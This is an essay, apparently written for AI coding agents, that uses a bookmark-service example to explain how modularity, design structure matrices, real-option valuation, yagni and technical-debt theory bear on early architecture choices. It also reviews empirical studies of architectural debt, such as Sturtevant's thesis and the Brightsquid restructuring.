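The database's column now has one cross. Replacing the database means changing only the storage code, and that would still be true with forty endpoints. But the storage interface's column has five crosses and will gain another with each new endpoint. If the agent gets the interface wrong, for example by providing no way to fetch a long list in pages, correcting it could affect every endpoint.

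The second table also slightly understates how much code has to change with a new database, because an interface doesn't always hide differences in what databases can do. If the update code relies on the database to make two changes together or not at all, and the new database can't guarantee this, the update code has to change too.

### Outside conditions

Baldwin and Clark developed their theory to explain how modularity had shaped the computer industry. In *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design*, Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues (2001) applied the theory to Parnas's indexing program to see whether it could also help people design software. They represented the program's designs as matrices, estimated their value, and got results consistent with Parnas's conclusions.

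They also extended the matrix to include outside conditions, which are facts that the designer doesn't control but that affect which choices make sense. Parnas had mentioned several in passing. For instance, packing characters tightly makes sense when memory is short but wastes time when there is little text.

In *Software Design Spaces*, Cai and Sullivan (2004) later modelled the same program with four such conditions: the input format, the amount of text, the size of the memory and the policy on when to sort. The amount of text is linked to seven of the 14 design decisions in their matrix for the flowchart design, but to three of 16 in the matrix for the information-hiding design. The information-hiding design protects most of the program from a change in outside conditions, as well as from changes in other code.

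For the bookmark service, an important outside condition is that one machine can handle all the traffic. An agent that assumes this might store bookmarks in a plain file, keep login sessions in the program's memory, and have the program delete old records every night. Each choice is reasonable, and no code connects them. When the service needs a second machine, all three cause problems at once. Each machine has its own file, users appear logged out whenever their request reaches the other machine, and the nightly job runs twice. A matrix that lists only the program's parts would show no link between these choices.

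### The smallest set of further changes

In *A Value-Oriented Theory of Modularity in Design*, Cai and Sullivan asked which other decisions might have to change if you change one. They found this harder to answer precisely than they had expected, because there is often more than one way to repair a design after a change.

Their 2004 paper answers it with minimal change sets. The analysis starts with a design in which all the decisions fit together, changes one decision and keeps that change. If the decisions no longer fit together, the next step is to find groups of other decisions that could be changed to repair the design. A group is a minimal change set if changing all of its decisions repairs the design but changing only some of them does not. One decision is coupled to another if, in some possible design, a change to the first puts the second in one of these sets.

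Suppose the bookmark service has one database that issues counting numbers, and the owner wants two databases that both accept new bookmarks. Sooner or later, both will issue the number 5,001 to different bookmarks. The owner could add a small service that hands out numbers to both databases. Or the owner could switch to UUIDs, but the phone app and a customer's script both rely on whole numbers, so they would have to change as well. There are therefore two minimal change sets:

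- the way the service issues numbers
- the type of identifier, the phone app and the customer's script

Changing all four would also work, but that set isn't minimal because changing only some of them is enough. Changing only the identifier type would break the app and the script.

A design structure matrix would have four crosses here but could not show that one change can be made instead of the other three. Cai and Sullivan call such matrices "very lossy" for this reason. The difference matters to the owner because an agent can add a number service in an afternoon, while the other repair needs a customer's cooperation.

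Cai and Sullivan calculated the minimal change sets for both of Parnas's designs and derived a matrix from them. This exposed mistakes in the matrices their group had drawn by hand. In the flowchart design, for example, the group had missed that the printing code depends indirectly on how the program stores the shifted lines, through the format of the sorted list. People who know a program well can evidently overlook a dependency with just one step in between, even in a program that Parnas thought a good programmer could write in a week or two.

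The calculation also linked two decisions that were supposed to be independent in the information-hiding design, how to store the original lines and how to store the shifted ones. The link runs through outside conditions, here the sizes of the text and the memory. For example, a design might start with a small text, a small memory, packed lines and full copies of the shifted lines. In the model, disk storage is worthwhile only for large texts, so moving the original lines to disk implies a large text. Full copies of a large text don't fit in a small memory, so they have to be replaced too.

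Cai and Sullivan considered this link arguably spurious, because choosing a disk doesn't make anyone's text longer. But they noted that a designer who finds disk storage too expensive might realistically ask the customer to accept a first version that handles only small texts, and that this agreement could affect other parts of the design. In their later paper, the modeller can specify that influence runs only one way, for example from an interface to the code behind it.

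The method is too slow for whole systems. The information-hiding model has only 20 variables, yet listing its 34,907 consistent combinations took about three hours, and finding the change sets took another 21 hours. Computers are much faster now than in 2004, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of decisions, and Cai and Sullivan proved that the problem is intractable in general. Someone also has to write down all the constraints. But for three or four decisions in a small service, an agent can work through the question in plain language, as in the example with the two databases.

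### Measures an agent can compute from code

Rough numbers can be useful even when an exact analysis is impractical. Cai and Sullivan's later paper opens with two engineers at a small company who believed their software's design was slowing down new features. They proposed restructuring it but had no figures to show the benefit, and their managers declined.

An agent can compute three simple measures in seconds, mostly from import statements, which list the other files and libraries a file uses.

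A part's direct dependents are the parts that use it themselves, marked by the crosses in its column. Its indirect dependents reach it only through other parts, as the phone app reaches the database in the first table. Cai and Sullivan found that Baldwin and Clark's model left the effects on indirect dependents out of the cost of replacing a module.

Alan MacCormack, John Rusnak and Carliss Baldwin introduced propagation cost in 2006 as a measure of a whole system. It estimates the share of the system that a change to a randomly chosen part could affect. To compute it, one adds a cross to the matrix wherever a part depends on another through a chain of any length. Every cell on the diagonal also gets a cross, since a change to a part always affects that part. The propagation cost is the number of crosses divided by the number of cells.

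The table below gives all three measures for the bookmark service, excluding the start-up code that connects everything. The last column shows a common variant in which the agent puts the storage interface and the storage code in the same file.

| | Database calls in every part | Separate storage interface | Interface and storage code in one file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Direct dependents of the database | 4 | 1 | 1 |
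| Indirect dependents of the database | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Propagation cost | 15/36 = 42% | 19/64 = 30% | 22/49 = 45% |

The one-file variant has the highest propagation cost, even though replacing the database means rewriting only one file. Every endpoint imports the storage file, and the storage file imports the database library, so the calculation counts every endpoint as exposed to the database. It doesn't account for the functions in between, which stop most changes from spreading. An agent that tried only to lower this number might conclude that the storage file was a mistake.

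For a single choice, the direct dependents are the better place to start. The indirect ones are parts that a change might reach, and the agent should check them before telling the user that they are affected. Neither count measures effort, because a cross can represent one call or three hundred. (Whether files with many such links also have more defects is a separate question, which researchers have studied in real projects.)

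### What the code leaves out

All three measures leave out stored data. The matrix for the bookmark service is the same whether the database is empty or holds a year of bookmarks, though moving those bookmarks may be the hardest part of switching. An agent can partly make up for this by counting the records and checking whether people are adding more while it works.

They also leave out anything outside the project. The customer's script is on the customer's computer, and the phone app may be in a separate project that the agent has never opened. The server's logs can show that an outside program requests a certain address every hour, but not what the program does with the response. A two-year contract with a database host, or a promise to a customer about where their data is stored, may not be written in any file. Even inside the project, a backup script can refer to a table by name without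 importing anything, so an agent should search for the name as well.

The most serious gap in counting direct dependents is that the count leaves out code nobody has written yet. On the first afternoon, nearly everything in the bookmark service has few dependents. A dozen test files may import the test tool, while the type of identifier appears in a line or two. The identifiers will be far harder to change a year later, even though the count makes the test tool look like the more worrying choice.

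The agent therefore has to estimate what will come to depend on a choice. Parnas's method suits this better than the measures do, because listing the decisions likely to change requires no existing code. The agent can also consider what the next feature will probably look like. Catal and colleagues found that models tend to keep using whichever supplier appears in a project's first file, and agents may well copy the structure of existing code similarly. If the first endpoint contains its own SQL, the next thirty-nine probably will too. Adding a storage interface before writing the second endpoint takes a few minutes and gives the agent a better example to follow for the rest.

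## What it is worth to keep a choice open

An agent that is unsure which database to use can choose one now, wait until it knows more, or choose one now and make it easy to replace. The best option depends on how likely the choice is to be wrong, how long a replacement would take, and how much harm a delay would do.

In an invented example, a team is considering a database that has a 40% chance of being wrong for its service, and replacing it would take 30 working days. Choosing it now would therefore lose the team an average of 12 days, which is 40% of 30. The team could instead let a trial customer use a prototype first, which would delay the project by 4 days and reveal which database the service needs. The team should wait, because 4 days is less than the expected loss of 12.

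If replacing the database took only 5 days, choosing now would carry an expected delay of 2 days, and waiting 4 days to avoid that delay would make no sense. Choosing now and waiting are equally good when a replacement takes 10 days.

The trial also has to be informative. If it exposes none of the wrong choices, the team loses 4 days and still faces an expected 12 days of replacement work. If it exposes half of them, the expected total is 10 days, 4 of waiting and 6 of replacement, which is slightly better than 12. If it exposes fewer than a third, waiting is worse than choosing now.

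The agent may have an alternative that takes less time. Suppose it spends one day putting the database behind a storage interface and writing tested scripts for moving the data, which cuts a later replacement from 30 days to 5. The expected time is then one day plus 40% of 5 days, or 3 days. That is better than waiting, and the customer gets the service sooner.

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to take a practical step later. Waiting can preserve a real option, and so can preparing for a replacement. Economists have studied options preserved by waiting since the 1970s, originally to decide what to do with wild land.

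### Waiting in order to learn

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a choice between preserving land and developing it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, set out the simplest version of the model. A planner decides in each of two periods whether to develop a piece of land, and development is irreversible. At first, the planner doesn't know how valuable the land would be in the second period if left wild or if developed, but finds out when that period begins.

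A planner who preserves the land can still choose either use later, with better information, whereas developing it at once commits the planner for both periods. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis misses this advantage because the planner replaces the uncertain future benefits with their averages and decides everything at the start. Fisher thought this approach might seem irrational but admitted to having used it too.

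The advantage of deciding later is

E[max(W, D)] − max(E[W], E[D])

Here W is the second-period benefit if the land stays wild, D is the benefit if it is developed, and E means the average over all possible futures. In the first term, the planner learns the true benefits and then picks the larger one. In the second, the planner has to choose in advance and picks the use with the better average. The first term is never smaller than the second, because a planner who learns the true benefits can still stick to the original plan.

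In the database example, a team that learns the truth before choosing loses no days to a wrong choice, while a team that chooses first loses 12 days on average (provided no other database has a lower average loss). The information is therefore worth 12 days. Getting it takes 4 days, so the team saves 8 on average.

Arrow and Fisher's followers interpreted this quantity as the value of information. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, whose 1994 book is the standard work on investment under uncertainty, interpreted a similar quantity as the value of being able to postpone an investment. Fisher showed that the two are mathematically the same. Postponing a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns from the delay, and they can benefit from that information only if there is still time to act on it. The OECD lists the opportunity to learn as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and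 irreversibility.

This matters for an agent because a delay doesn't produce information by itself. Leaving the database undecided for a week helps if a customer is trying the prototype or an engineer is measuring the traffic. It achieves nothing if the agent will know exactly as much next Monday. In some cases the user already has the missing fact, such as that two more companies will join in March, and the agent could have it within a minute by asking. (When a question justifies the interruption is a separate matter.)

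### How far the benefits must exceed the cost

The textbook rule is to invest if the present value of the expected benefits is at least as large as the cost. Pindyck (1990) used a small example in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* to show why this rule fails when the investor can wait and cannot get the money back.

A firm can build a factory for $800 that will make one widget a year forever, at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory's expected revenue is worth $1,100 today, so building it now brings an expected gain of $300.

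The firm could wait a year and build only if the price rises. It would give up the first year's sale, and half the time it would build nothing, but it would avoid ending up with an $800 factory worth only $550. Pindyck calculated that this plan is worth $386 today, $86 more than building at once, so the freedom to wait is worth $86. The firm should build at once only if the chance of a price rise were above 88%, or if the factory cost less than $642.

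McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, solved a more general problem in which the value of a project keeps changing unpredictably and the investor can commit at any time. In Pindyck's notation, the investor should commit when the project's value V first reaches

V* = β/(β − 1) × I

where

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √( [(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ² )

The symbols have these meanings:

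- V is today's value of everything the project is expected to bring in, and V* is the level at which the investor should commit.
- I is the cost of the investment, none of which the investor can recover.
- r is the discount rate, here the interest rate on a safe loan.
- δ is the payout rate, the yearly income from a finished project as a share of its value. Anyone who waits goes without this income.
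- σ is the volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in V.
- β has no everyday meaning. It combines the three rates and is always greater than 1 when the payout rate is positive.

Suppose the discount rate and the payout rate are both 4% and the volatility is 20%. Then r − δ is zero, and β = 0.5 + √(0.25 + 0.08/0.04) = 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. The threshold is 2/(2 − 1) = 2 times the cost, so a project that costs $1 million should be worth $2 million before the investor commits. Under the textbook rule, the investor would commit at $1 million. Pindyck considered a volatility of 20% to 30% conservative for many projects.

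Putting other values into the formula shows how much the threshold depends on them. The discount rate is 4% throughout.

| Volatility | Threshold with a 4% payout rate | Threshold with an 8% payout rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 × cost | 1.1 × cost |
| 20% | 2.0 × cost | 1.4 × cost |
| 30% | 2.8 × cost | 1.8 × cost |

The case for waiting is stronger when there is more uncertainty and weaker when waiting means losing more income. A user who has to show a client a working service tomorrow loses a lot by waiting, so the threshold for committing is close to the plain cost, and the agent should pick something sensible. A company replacing a billing system that still works loses little by taking another month.

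The possibility that an opportunity will vanish also favours committing early. In McDonald and Siegel's 1982 working paper, an inventor who delays a new product may find that a rival has launched a better one, making the project worthless. Adding a 10% yearly chance of this to the example with 20% volatility lowers the threshold from 2 to about 1.5 times the cost.

The cost in the formula is money the investor can never recover. Most early software choices are easy to reverse, so agents should not be told to demand benefits of twice the cost before they install anything. If a team can replace its test tool in an afternoon, very little is at stake, and waiting for more information about test tools would take longer than switching. The theory applies only to choices that are hard to reverse, and only to the money or work that would be wasted if the team later changed its mind.

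### The value of a replaceable module

Clark and Baldwin also estimated what the freedom to replace a module is worth. Their measure, net option value, applies to one module at a time:

net option value = the larger of 0 and the maximum over k of [σ√n · Q(k) − c·n·k − Z]

The owner of a system can pay for k separate attempts at a better version of a module, then install the best one, or keep the old version if none is an improvement. The formula gives the most profitable number of attempts.

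Baldwin and Clark measure the size of the module, n, by the amount of design work in it. σ now stands for technical potential, which is how widely the quality of new versions varies. They chose the letter because technical potential works like volatility in financial option theory. The spread of possible results grows only with the square root of n because good and bad luck in different parts of a large module partly cancel out.

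Q(k) is the expected result of the best of k attempts, on a scale where a typical spread is 1 and the existing version is 0. Its value is about 0.40 for one attempt, 0.68 for two, 0.89 for three and 1.05 for four. Each extra attempt helps, but by less than the one before. In *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*, Clark and Baldwin (2002) note that Q(k) is both a statistical function and a real-option function, because the owner can see all the results before choosing.

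The remaining terms are costs. Each attempt costs c per unit of size, so k attempts at a module of size n cost c·n·k. Z is the cost of redesigning the modules that depend on this one. A design structure matrix marks those modules with crosses in this module's column.

Suppose the spread (σ√n) for the bookmark service's storage module is worth 10 days of work, and each attempt at a better module takes 2 days. The numbers below leave out Z for now.

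| Attempts | Expected gain from the best one | Cost of the attempts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 days | 2 days | 2.0 days |
| 2 | 6.8 days | 4 days | 2.8 days |
| 3 | 8.9 days | 6 days | 2.9 days |
| 4 | 10.5 days | 8 days | 2.5 days |

Three attempts are best, with a value of 2.9 days. If all the database code is in one file and adjusting the rest takes half a day, the net option value is 2.4 days. If forty endpoints contain their own database calls and each takes half a day to change, Z is 20 days, so the option is worth nothing and the owner will keep the old database even if a better one exists.

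The option is worth more when each attempt takes less time. If an agent can produce a trial version in one day instead of two, five or six attempts become worthwhile, and the option's value before subtracting Z rises from 2.9 to 6.7 days. As long as Z stays small, a user whose agent can quickly try several databases therefore has more to gain from a clean storage interface than a user who would have to do the work by hand.

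A thesis by Stevens applies the formula to a house. The foundations have a net option value of 0, and the wiring has a value of 0.42. An owner can replace the wiring and leave most of the house as it was, but changing the foundations affects everything built on them. The values aren't sums of money and are best for comparing modules with each other.

Better foundations would be well worth looking for if nothing rested on them. In a recalculation that is not in the thesis, setting Z to 0 and leaving Stevens's other figures unchanged gives the foundations a net option value of about 0.38, nearly as much as the wiring. The cost of changing the parts that depend on the foundations cancels all of that value.

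A database with calls all over the program is in the same position as the foundations. By scattering those calls, the agent made it pointless for the owner to look for a better database, even though better ones are no rarer or harder to find than before.

To value a whole system, Clark and Baldwin add up the net option values of its modules and subtract the cost of creating the modular structure. If the result is positive, the structure is worth building. In *Valuing modularity as a real option*, Gamba and Fusari (2009) point out that this cost usually rises with the number of modules, because more modules need more rules to work together. An agent that put an interface around every small part of the bookmark service would soon spend more on the interfaces than they were worth.

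Designers can use technical potential to help decide where to put interfaces. The code that deletes a bookmark either works or doesn't, so three fresh attempts at it would produce nearly identical results. But one search method may find what people want far more often than another, so a boundary around the search code is more valuable, even if both pieces of code are the same length.

### Numbers that are hard to obtain

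Small changes in the inputs can have a large effect on the result. When Stevens changed the redesign costs of two modules, the total for the house rose from 1.04 to 1.55, an increase of about 49% (the thesis gives 55%). The two pairs of cost estimates could easily lead someone to opposite conclusions about whether to pay for a modular design, and a house is much better understood than a new web service.

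Technical potential is even harder to estimate than cost. An agent would have to know how much better or worse the service would be with databases that nobody has tried in it. The formula also assumes that the owner can rank the finished attempts. An agent can quickly rank three storage modules by speed, but learning which is easiest to repair at night may take a year of use.

The models also rely on a financial method that may not suit every project. The standard way to value an option on a share is to build a portfolio of other assets that rises and falls with the option, then use their market prices. Pindyck applied this method to factories by assuming that some traded asset moves in step with the project's value. This assumption is reasonable for a copper mine, because copper has a market price, but he acknowledged that it might fail for a new product unrelated to any existing one.

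Software choices usually fall into that second group. No share or commodity rises in price when Drizzle turns out to suit the bookmark service better than Prisma. Gamba and Fusari, who extended Baldwin and Clark's model to let values change over time, made the usual assumption that the value of a design behaves like the price of a traded security. They suggested estimating the volatility of that value from the design's expected revenues and costs, or from a listed company with similar risks. A large manufacturer might be able to do this, but the owner of a small web service has no revenue history and no comparable listed company.

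Pindyck showed that an investor without a matching asset can still compare the expected results of each plan directly, as in the database example at the start, and the solution has the same form. But the investor then has no objective way to set the discount rate, so two sensible people can value the same flexibility differently, with no market price to show who is right.

There is also little evidence from real software. Sullivan and colleagues found agreement with Parnas, but this is a weak test because programmers had accepted his conclusions long before 2001. A stronger test would use the formula to predict which modules teams will replace, then check whether they do.

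An agent can most reliably use the formulas to judge what raises or lowers an option's value. An option is worth more when the future is uncertain, when better alternatives are likely to appear and when few other parts depend on the choice. The difference between calculated values of 2.4 and 2.1 days is too small to justify choosing one design over another, but the difference between half a day of changes and twenty days is large enough to matter even if the estimates are quite inaccurate.

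### The case against unused flexibility

Programmers have a strong objection to preparing for the future, which they call "yagni" ("you aren't gonna need it"). The phrase goes back to a conversation in which the programmer Kent Beck gave this reply whenever his colleague Chet Hendrickson proposed adding something the system would soon need.

Fowler (2015) explained the reasoning in *Yagni* with an invented company that insures ships. Its programmers are working on prices for storm damage and expect to need prices for piracy in six months. They could build both now. But a navy may wipe out the pirates in the meantime, and then the team has wasted the work. Even if the pirates survive, the storm insurance goes on sale two months late, which costs the company two months of revenue. Until the piracy code is needed, it also makes the rest of the software harder to change. By then, the programmers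 may have learned that they built it wrong and have to repair it.

Fowler estimated that a planned feature has at least a two-in-three chance of being unnecessary. He based this on an analysis of Microsoft products by Kohavi and colleagues, in which only a third of carefully planned features improved what they were meant to improve. Those were features for users, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a team will need to replace its database. But Fowler applied the same argument to abstractions that programmers add for future flexibility, since they may never need the abstraction or may find that it doesn't fit what they need.

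This objection applies to the storage interface. In the opening example, the interface took one day to prepare and saved 25 days if there was a replacement, so it was worthwhile if the chance of a replacement was above 4%. If it also adds 15 minutes to the work on each of forty endpoints, that is another 10 hours, and the break-even chance rises to about 9%. A family's recipe collection will probably stay on one machine for as long as anyone uses it, so the chance may well be lower than that, and the agent should leave the interface out.

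Beck's *The Cost YAGNI Was Never About* bases its argument on option theory. Beck, surprised that an AI model didn't understand yagni, published an explanation written by a model for other models to read. It says that anyone who builds structure before it is needed gives up the option to build the right structure later, with better information, and also pays earlier than necessary. Yagni was never about the cost of writing code, so both losses remain when an agent can write it almost for free. Cheap code even makes the mistake more tempting, and users will understand the extra structure less because they didn't write it.

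The point about timing is sound and consistent with the work of McDonald and Siegel. An agent that adds user accounts, a message queue and support for five languages to a bookmark service has made commitments that the user may have to work around. But Beck goes too far in claiming that even a correct guess leaves people worse off than waiting. If a day of work now reliably saves 25 days next year, waiting is worse at any ordinary discount rate. Beck replies that it is only a prediction that a later change will take a lot of work. That is true, but it is also only a prediction that the change will be easy or never needed, and the only way to choose between these predictions is to estimate how likely each one is.

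Fowler's version leaves more room for such cases. He wrote that yagni doesn't apply to preparations that add no complexity, or to work that makes software easier to modify, because yagni depends on code that is easy to change. He recommends imagining the later change in detail, which usually shows that it won't be much harder than making the change now. Occasionally this reveals a small step that would make the later change far easier, such as keeping all the error messages in one table so that someone can translate them.

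In *PAGNIs*, Willison (2021) collected exceptions under the name "probably are gonna need its", starting from a list by Luke Page. They include logging, version numbers for an interface that other programs use, creation dates on records, and letting a user have several of something instead of one. Most of these take minutes to add at the start. Agents usually added a creation date to the bookmark service without being asked.

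Fowler believes that yagni rarely causes serious problems, and that people remember the times it did more easily than the many times it saved work, but he gives no figures. Even if he is right that serious problems are rare, a few could outweigh many small savings. For example, a wrong guess about identifiers can affect every customer, which is much worse than losing an hour to a wrong guess about an error-message table.

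### Shortcuts in projects that may not survive

Many projects that people ask agents to build will be abandoned within weeks, so their owners may never face the consequences of a poor early choice. *Strategic Technical Debt* (Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari, 2026) develops this idea into a theory of when shortcuts are rational. It treats technical debt, the future work that a shortcut creates, as a loan that the borrower repays only if the project succeeds.

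Their basic model has a new product that will succeed with probability p. The team can build it carefully at cost C_r or quickly at a lower cost C_s. If the quick version succeeds, the team must spend a further D to make it fit for long-term use. If the product fails, the team may be able to reuse some of the code in its next attempt, and S is the extra value that the careful version would have for this purpose. Leaving out the discount for later costs, the quick version is the better choice if

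C_r − C_s > pD + (1 − p)S

Suppose the careful version of a product takes 20 days to build and the quick version takes 8, but the quick version would need 25 days of repairs if the product succeeded. The quick version saves 12 days now. If the product has a 30% chance of success and failure would end the project, the expected repair time is 7.5 days, so the team should build the quick version. At a 60% chance, the expected repair time is 15 days, so the team should build the careful version.

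The result is different when a failed product leads to another attempt. If the careful code would save the team 14 days on the next product, the right-hand side is 17.3 days at a 30% chance of success, well above the 12 days the shortcut saves. The careful version is better here however small the chance of success. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari use this to correct the popular belief that the most uncertain projects justify the most shortcuts. The belief holds for an experiment the team will discard if it fails, but it can be wrong for one that will send the team in a new direction.

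They then extend the model to a series of experiments. After each one, the team updates its estimate of success and decides whether to experiment again, give up or launch the product in earnest. In their illustrative calculation, a team that gives its idea a 30% chance should count a postponed repair at about 23% of its full cost. As shortcuts accumulate, the team needs more confidence to launch, because launching means making all the postponed repairs. It should launch once it is 57% confident if it has postponed no repairs, but wait until it is 88% confident if it has postponed the largest amount in the calculation.

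The argument applies only to shortcuts whose consequences would disappear if the project ended. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari call these shortcuts strategic, and call a shortcut toxic if it can do harm in the meantime. Building a service that can handle only one customer company is a strategic shortcut. Leaving a security hole unfixed is toxic, because someone may steal users' data next week whether or not the product ever succeeds. Missing backups of irreplaceable data and undisclosed violations of data-protection rules are toxic for the same reason.

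They show that a toxic shortcut is never better than the same shortcut without the hazard. A hazardous quick build can sometimes beat a careful one, as it did in 7% to 18% of the situations in one set of calculations, which ruled out a stronger claim in an earlier draft. The weaker result is still useful for an agent. A user who wants a prototype by tonight may be right to accept a plain file instead of a database, but that is no reason to leave the file open to the whole internet, and the agent can usually avoid doing so.

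Shortcuts that spoil an experiment are also toxic in this scheme. For example, a team that launches a prototype to learn whether people want it, but doesn't record who uses it, saves an hour of work and loses the information it needed.

The paper's idea of contagious debt is the closest to the problem of default choices. This debt arises when a shortcut sits in an interface that other parts use, so the shortcut becomes harder to repair with each new part that relies on it. Sequential numbers in the bookmark service's public addresses are an example. They do no harm if the service fails in its first month, but if it succeeds, each new customer script makes them harder to replace, so the repair is hardest in the case where the owner has to make it. The paper's formal model cannot represent this, because it adds a fixed amount of debt for each quick experiment. The paper discusses contagious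 debt only informally and leaves the mathematics for later work.

The limit they put on repair costs may not hold after launch. Before launch, repairing a quick version should never cost more than rebuilding it from scratch with what the team has learned. Afterwards, a new version has to take over the stored data and reproduce behaviour that users rely on, so it can cost more than the careful version would have cost at the start. Yet they also recommend, based on their model, leaving most repairs until the team decides to launch in earnest, and they acknowledge this tension. A team that follows the advice has to make the repairs before real users arrive, when it will be under the most pressure to skip them.

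Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari also argue that AI agents weaken the case for shortcuts, because careful code now takes little effort too. Their rule only partly supports this. If an agent cuts the effort of the careful build, the quick build, the later repair and the reuse of code to a tenth, both sides of the inequality shrink by the same factor and the answer stays the same. Shortcuts become less attractive if the repair involves something agents cannot speed up, such as waiting for customers to update their scripts, because D then shrinks by a smaller factor than the initial saving.

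The working paper is theoretical and has no empirical results. Its percentages come from chosen inputs, not measured projects. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari have specified two main tests. One would examine whether teams make most of their repairs just after evidence that a product is succeeding, and the other would measure how much old code survives when a young company changes direction. They plan to follow projects from the beginning, including those that fail, to avoid studying only successes. Until someone runs such tests, the theory offers a consistent way to think about shortcuts but no evidence that teams who follow it do better.

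An agent would also need to know how likely the project is to survive, which it can rarely tell from the user's first message. The same request for a bookmark service could come from someone trying out an idea over a weekend or from a company that has already sold it to a customer. Even if the agent asks and the user answers honestly, the answer can go out of date, because people keep using prototypes they meant to throw away. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari therefore recommend reclassifying a shortcut when something outside the project first depends on it, or when it has survived a number of releases that the team set in advance. In the bookmark service, the first customer script that uses a sequential ID would be a reason to reconsider the identifiers while there is only one script to change.

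## What architectural debt has cost in measured projects

Architectural technical debt is the future work created by structural or technology choices that favour quick delivery over later change. Like a loan, it has a principal, which is the work needed to correct the choice, and interest, which is the extra work the team has to do until then, such as spending longer on changes and fixing more bugs.

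Suppose all forty endpoints in the bookmark service contain their own database calls, and moving the calls behind a storage interface would take 10 days. Those 10 days are the principal. Until someone does the work, each change to how the service stores data requires editing many endpoints, which adds half a day of work a month. That extra work is the interest. After 20 months it adds up to 10 days, as long as the repair would have taken, and the repair still has to be done.

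Architectural debt can have a large principal but low interest. For example, replacing the sequential ID numbers in a private tool might take a lot of work, but keeping them causes no trouble. The choice only hurts an owner who later needs to reverse it.

Architectural debt is also harder to notice than untidy code. Anyone who opens a file can see a badly named variable or a copied passage. Sutoyo, Avgeriou and Capiluppi (2025) point out in *Tracing the Lifecycle of Architecture Technical Debt in Software Systems* that architectural debt lies in decisions and dependencies, and often causes no failing tests or errors until the system grows or has to change. They started from remarks in which programmers admitted to debt in 103 open-source Apache Software Foundation projects. Earlier researchers had labelled only 116 of 4,741 such remarks in issue reports, pull requests and commit messages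 as architectural. When the three authors checked those 116, they all agreed on only 57.

### Where practitioners think debt comes from

Early choices of technology and structure come first when software staff rank the sources of their debt. Ernst, Bellomo and colleagues (2015), in *Measure It?*, surveyed people at two multinational companies and a government research laboratory. Of the 1,831 people who began the survey, 536 answered every question. Respondents ranked 14 possible sources of debt in their current or latest project, and 54% put bad architecture choices in their top three, compared with the 21% expected from random ranking. Overly complex code and missing documentation came next.

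The survey also asked respondents for examples in their own words. Ernst and colleagues classed 73% of these examples as architecture choices, a category that included the choice of libraries and frameworks. An agent makes these kinds of choices in the first minutes of a project.

Most of the respondents' examples involved decisions that other people had made long before, probably on purpose and for reasons that may have been sound then. Respondents seldom described careless work. The problem appeared later, when the system had to do something its designers had not expected. Among people with systems at least six years old, 89% called architecture a significant source of debt, compared with 80% of people with systems under three years old.

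The survey measured opinions, which nobody checked against records of time or money. Ernst and colleagues sent it to more than 18,000 addresses, and fewer than 3% of the invitations led to a complete response. People who already worried about debt were probably more likely to reply. The researchers acknowledged that their institute's reputation for architecture research might have influenced the answers. The 73% figure is less reliable than the 54% figure because the two researchers who sorted the examples had only low to moderate agreement and used the first researcher's label whenever they disagreed. Ernst and colleagues also expected small teams with new projects to worry less about old decisions, and many people who use agents are in that position.

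### Defects, output and staff turnover

Records from a single large software firm suggest that tangled structure is expensive. Sturtevant's MIT doctoral thesis, *System Design and the Cost of Architectural Complexity* (2013), studied eight successive versions of one product at a company he called Iron Bridge. He scored the complexity of tens of thousands of source files by how many other files each was linked to, directly or through chains (the same links that propagation cost counts). The method identifies large groups of files that depend on each other in circles, so nobody can treat one part as separate from the rest.

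Sturtevant then compared these scores with the firm's records of bug fixes, code written and staff departures. Differences in architectural complexity could account for a threefold increase in defect density, a 50% drop in developer productivity and a tenfold increase in staff turnover.

But the most tangled files may also do the most difficult work. A program's central calculation would probably have more bugs than its help screen even in a perfectly modular design. Sturtevant's statistical models adjusted for other differences between files and developers, but they could only account for what the firm recorded. The thesis also measured productivity in lines of code, so a developer who spends a week finding a two-line fix looks unproductive whether the delay came from bad structure or a hard problem.

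*Technical debt and system architecture* (MacCormack and Sturtevant, 2016) examines how coupling, the degree to which parts of a system depend on each other, affects work related to defects. In a review of coupling research, Sutoyo and colleagues report that tightly coupled parts at the core of a system often cost more to maintain than loosely coupled ones.

This research is about how a program's code is organized, so it does not show whether PostgreSQL was a better choice than a plain file. It gives an agent more reason to keep database calls in one place than to choose any particular database.

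### A system before and after repair

Comparing one system before and after restructuring avoids some of these problems, because the product and the company stay the same. *A Longitudinal Study of Identifying and Paying Down Architectural Debt* (Nayebi, Cai and colleagues, 2018) followed Brightsquid, a start-up that provides secure messaging for doctors and dentists. Between January and March 2018, the company restructured the code its products share. The work took 563.8 hours, or about 14 weeks for one full-time person.

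| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Source files | 1,713 | 711 |
| Average time to fix a bug | 10.7 days | 7.3 days |
| Lines changed per bug fix | 102 | 34 |
| Change requests completed in five months | 71 | 150 |
| Bugs reported in about six months | 157 | 310 |
| Propagation cost | 6% | 6% |

A team of the same size completed twice as many requests, and the time needed to build the software fell by 83%.

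Nayebi and colleagues' main result is that the average time to close an issue fell by 72%. This figure covers only files whose structural flaws the company had repaired, and it compares 51 issues before the repairs with 13 after. A few unusually easy issues could have changed the average a lot. The 32% drop in bug-fixing time in the table is more reliable because it is based on more bugs: 24 before and 78 after if it covers only the shared code, and more if it covers all the bugs the company fixed.

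Nayebi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show the restructuring caused the gains. Brightsquid removed old features and business rules along with the structural flaws, and more than half of the files disappeared. Only about 28% of the restructuring time went on removing architectural debt. Some of the improvement may therefore have come simply from having less software to maintain. Reported bugs nearly doubled, which the company's architect put down to new features. Two of the paper's authors worked for Brightsquid, and the researchers interviewed only four people there.

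We also can't tell from the study how long the restructuring took to save as much work as it required. The study gives the hours spent on restructuring but measures later bug fixes in days from start to finish, and a bug that stays open for a week may need only an hour of work.

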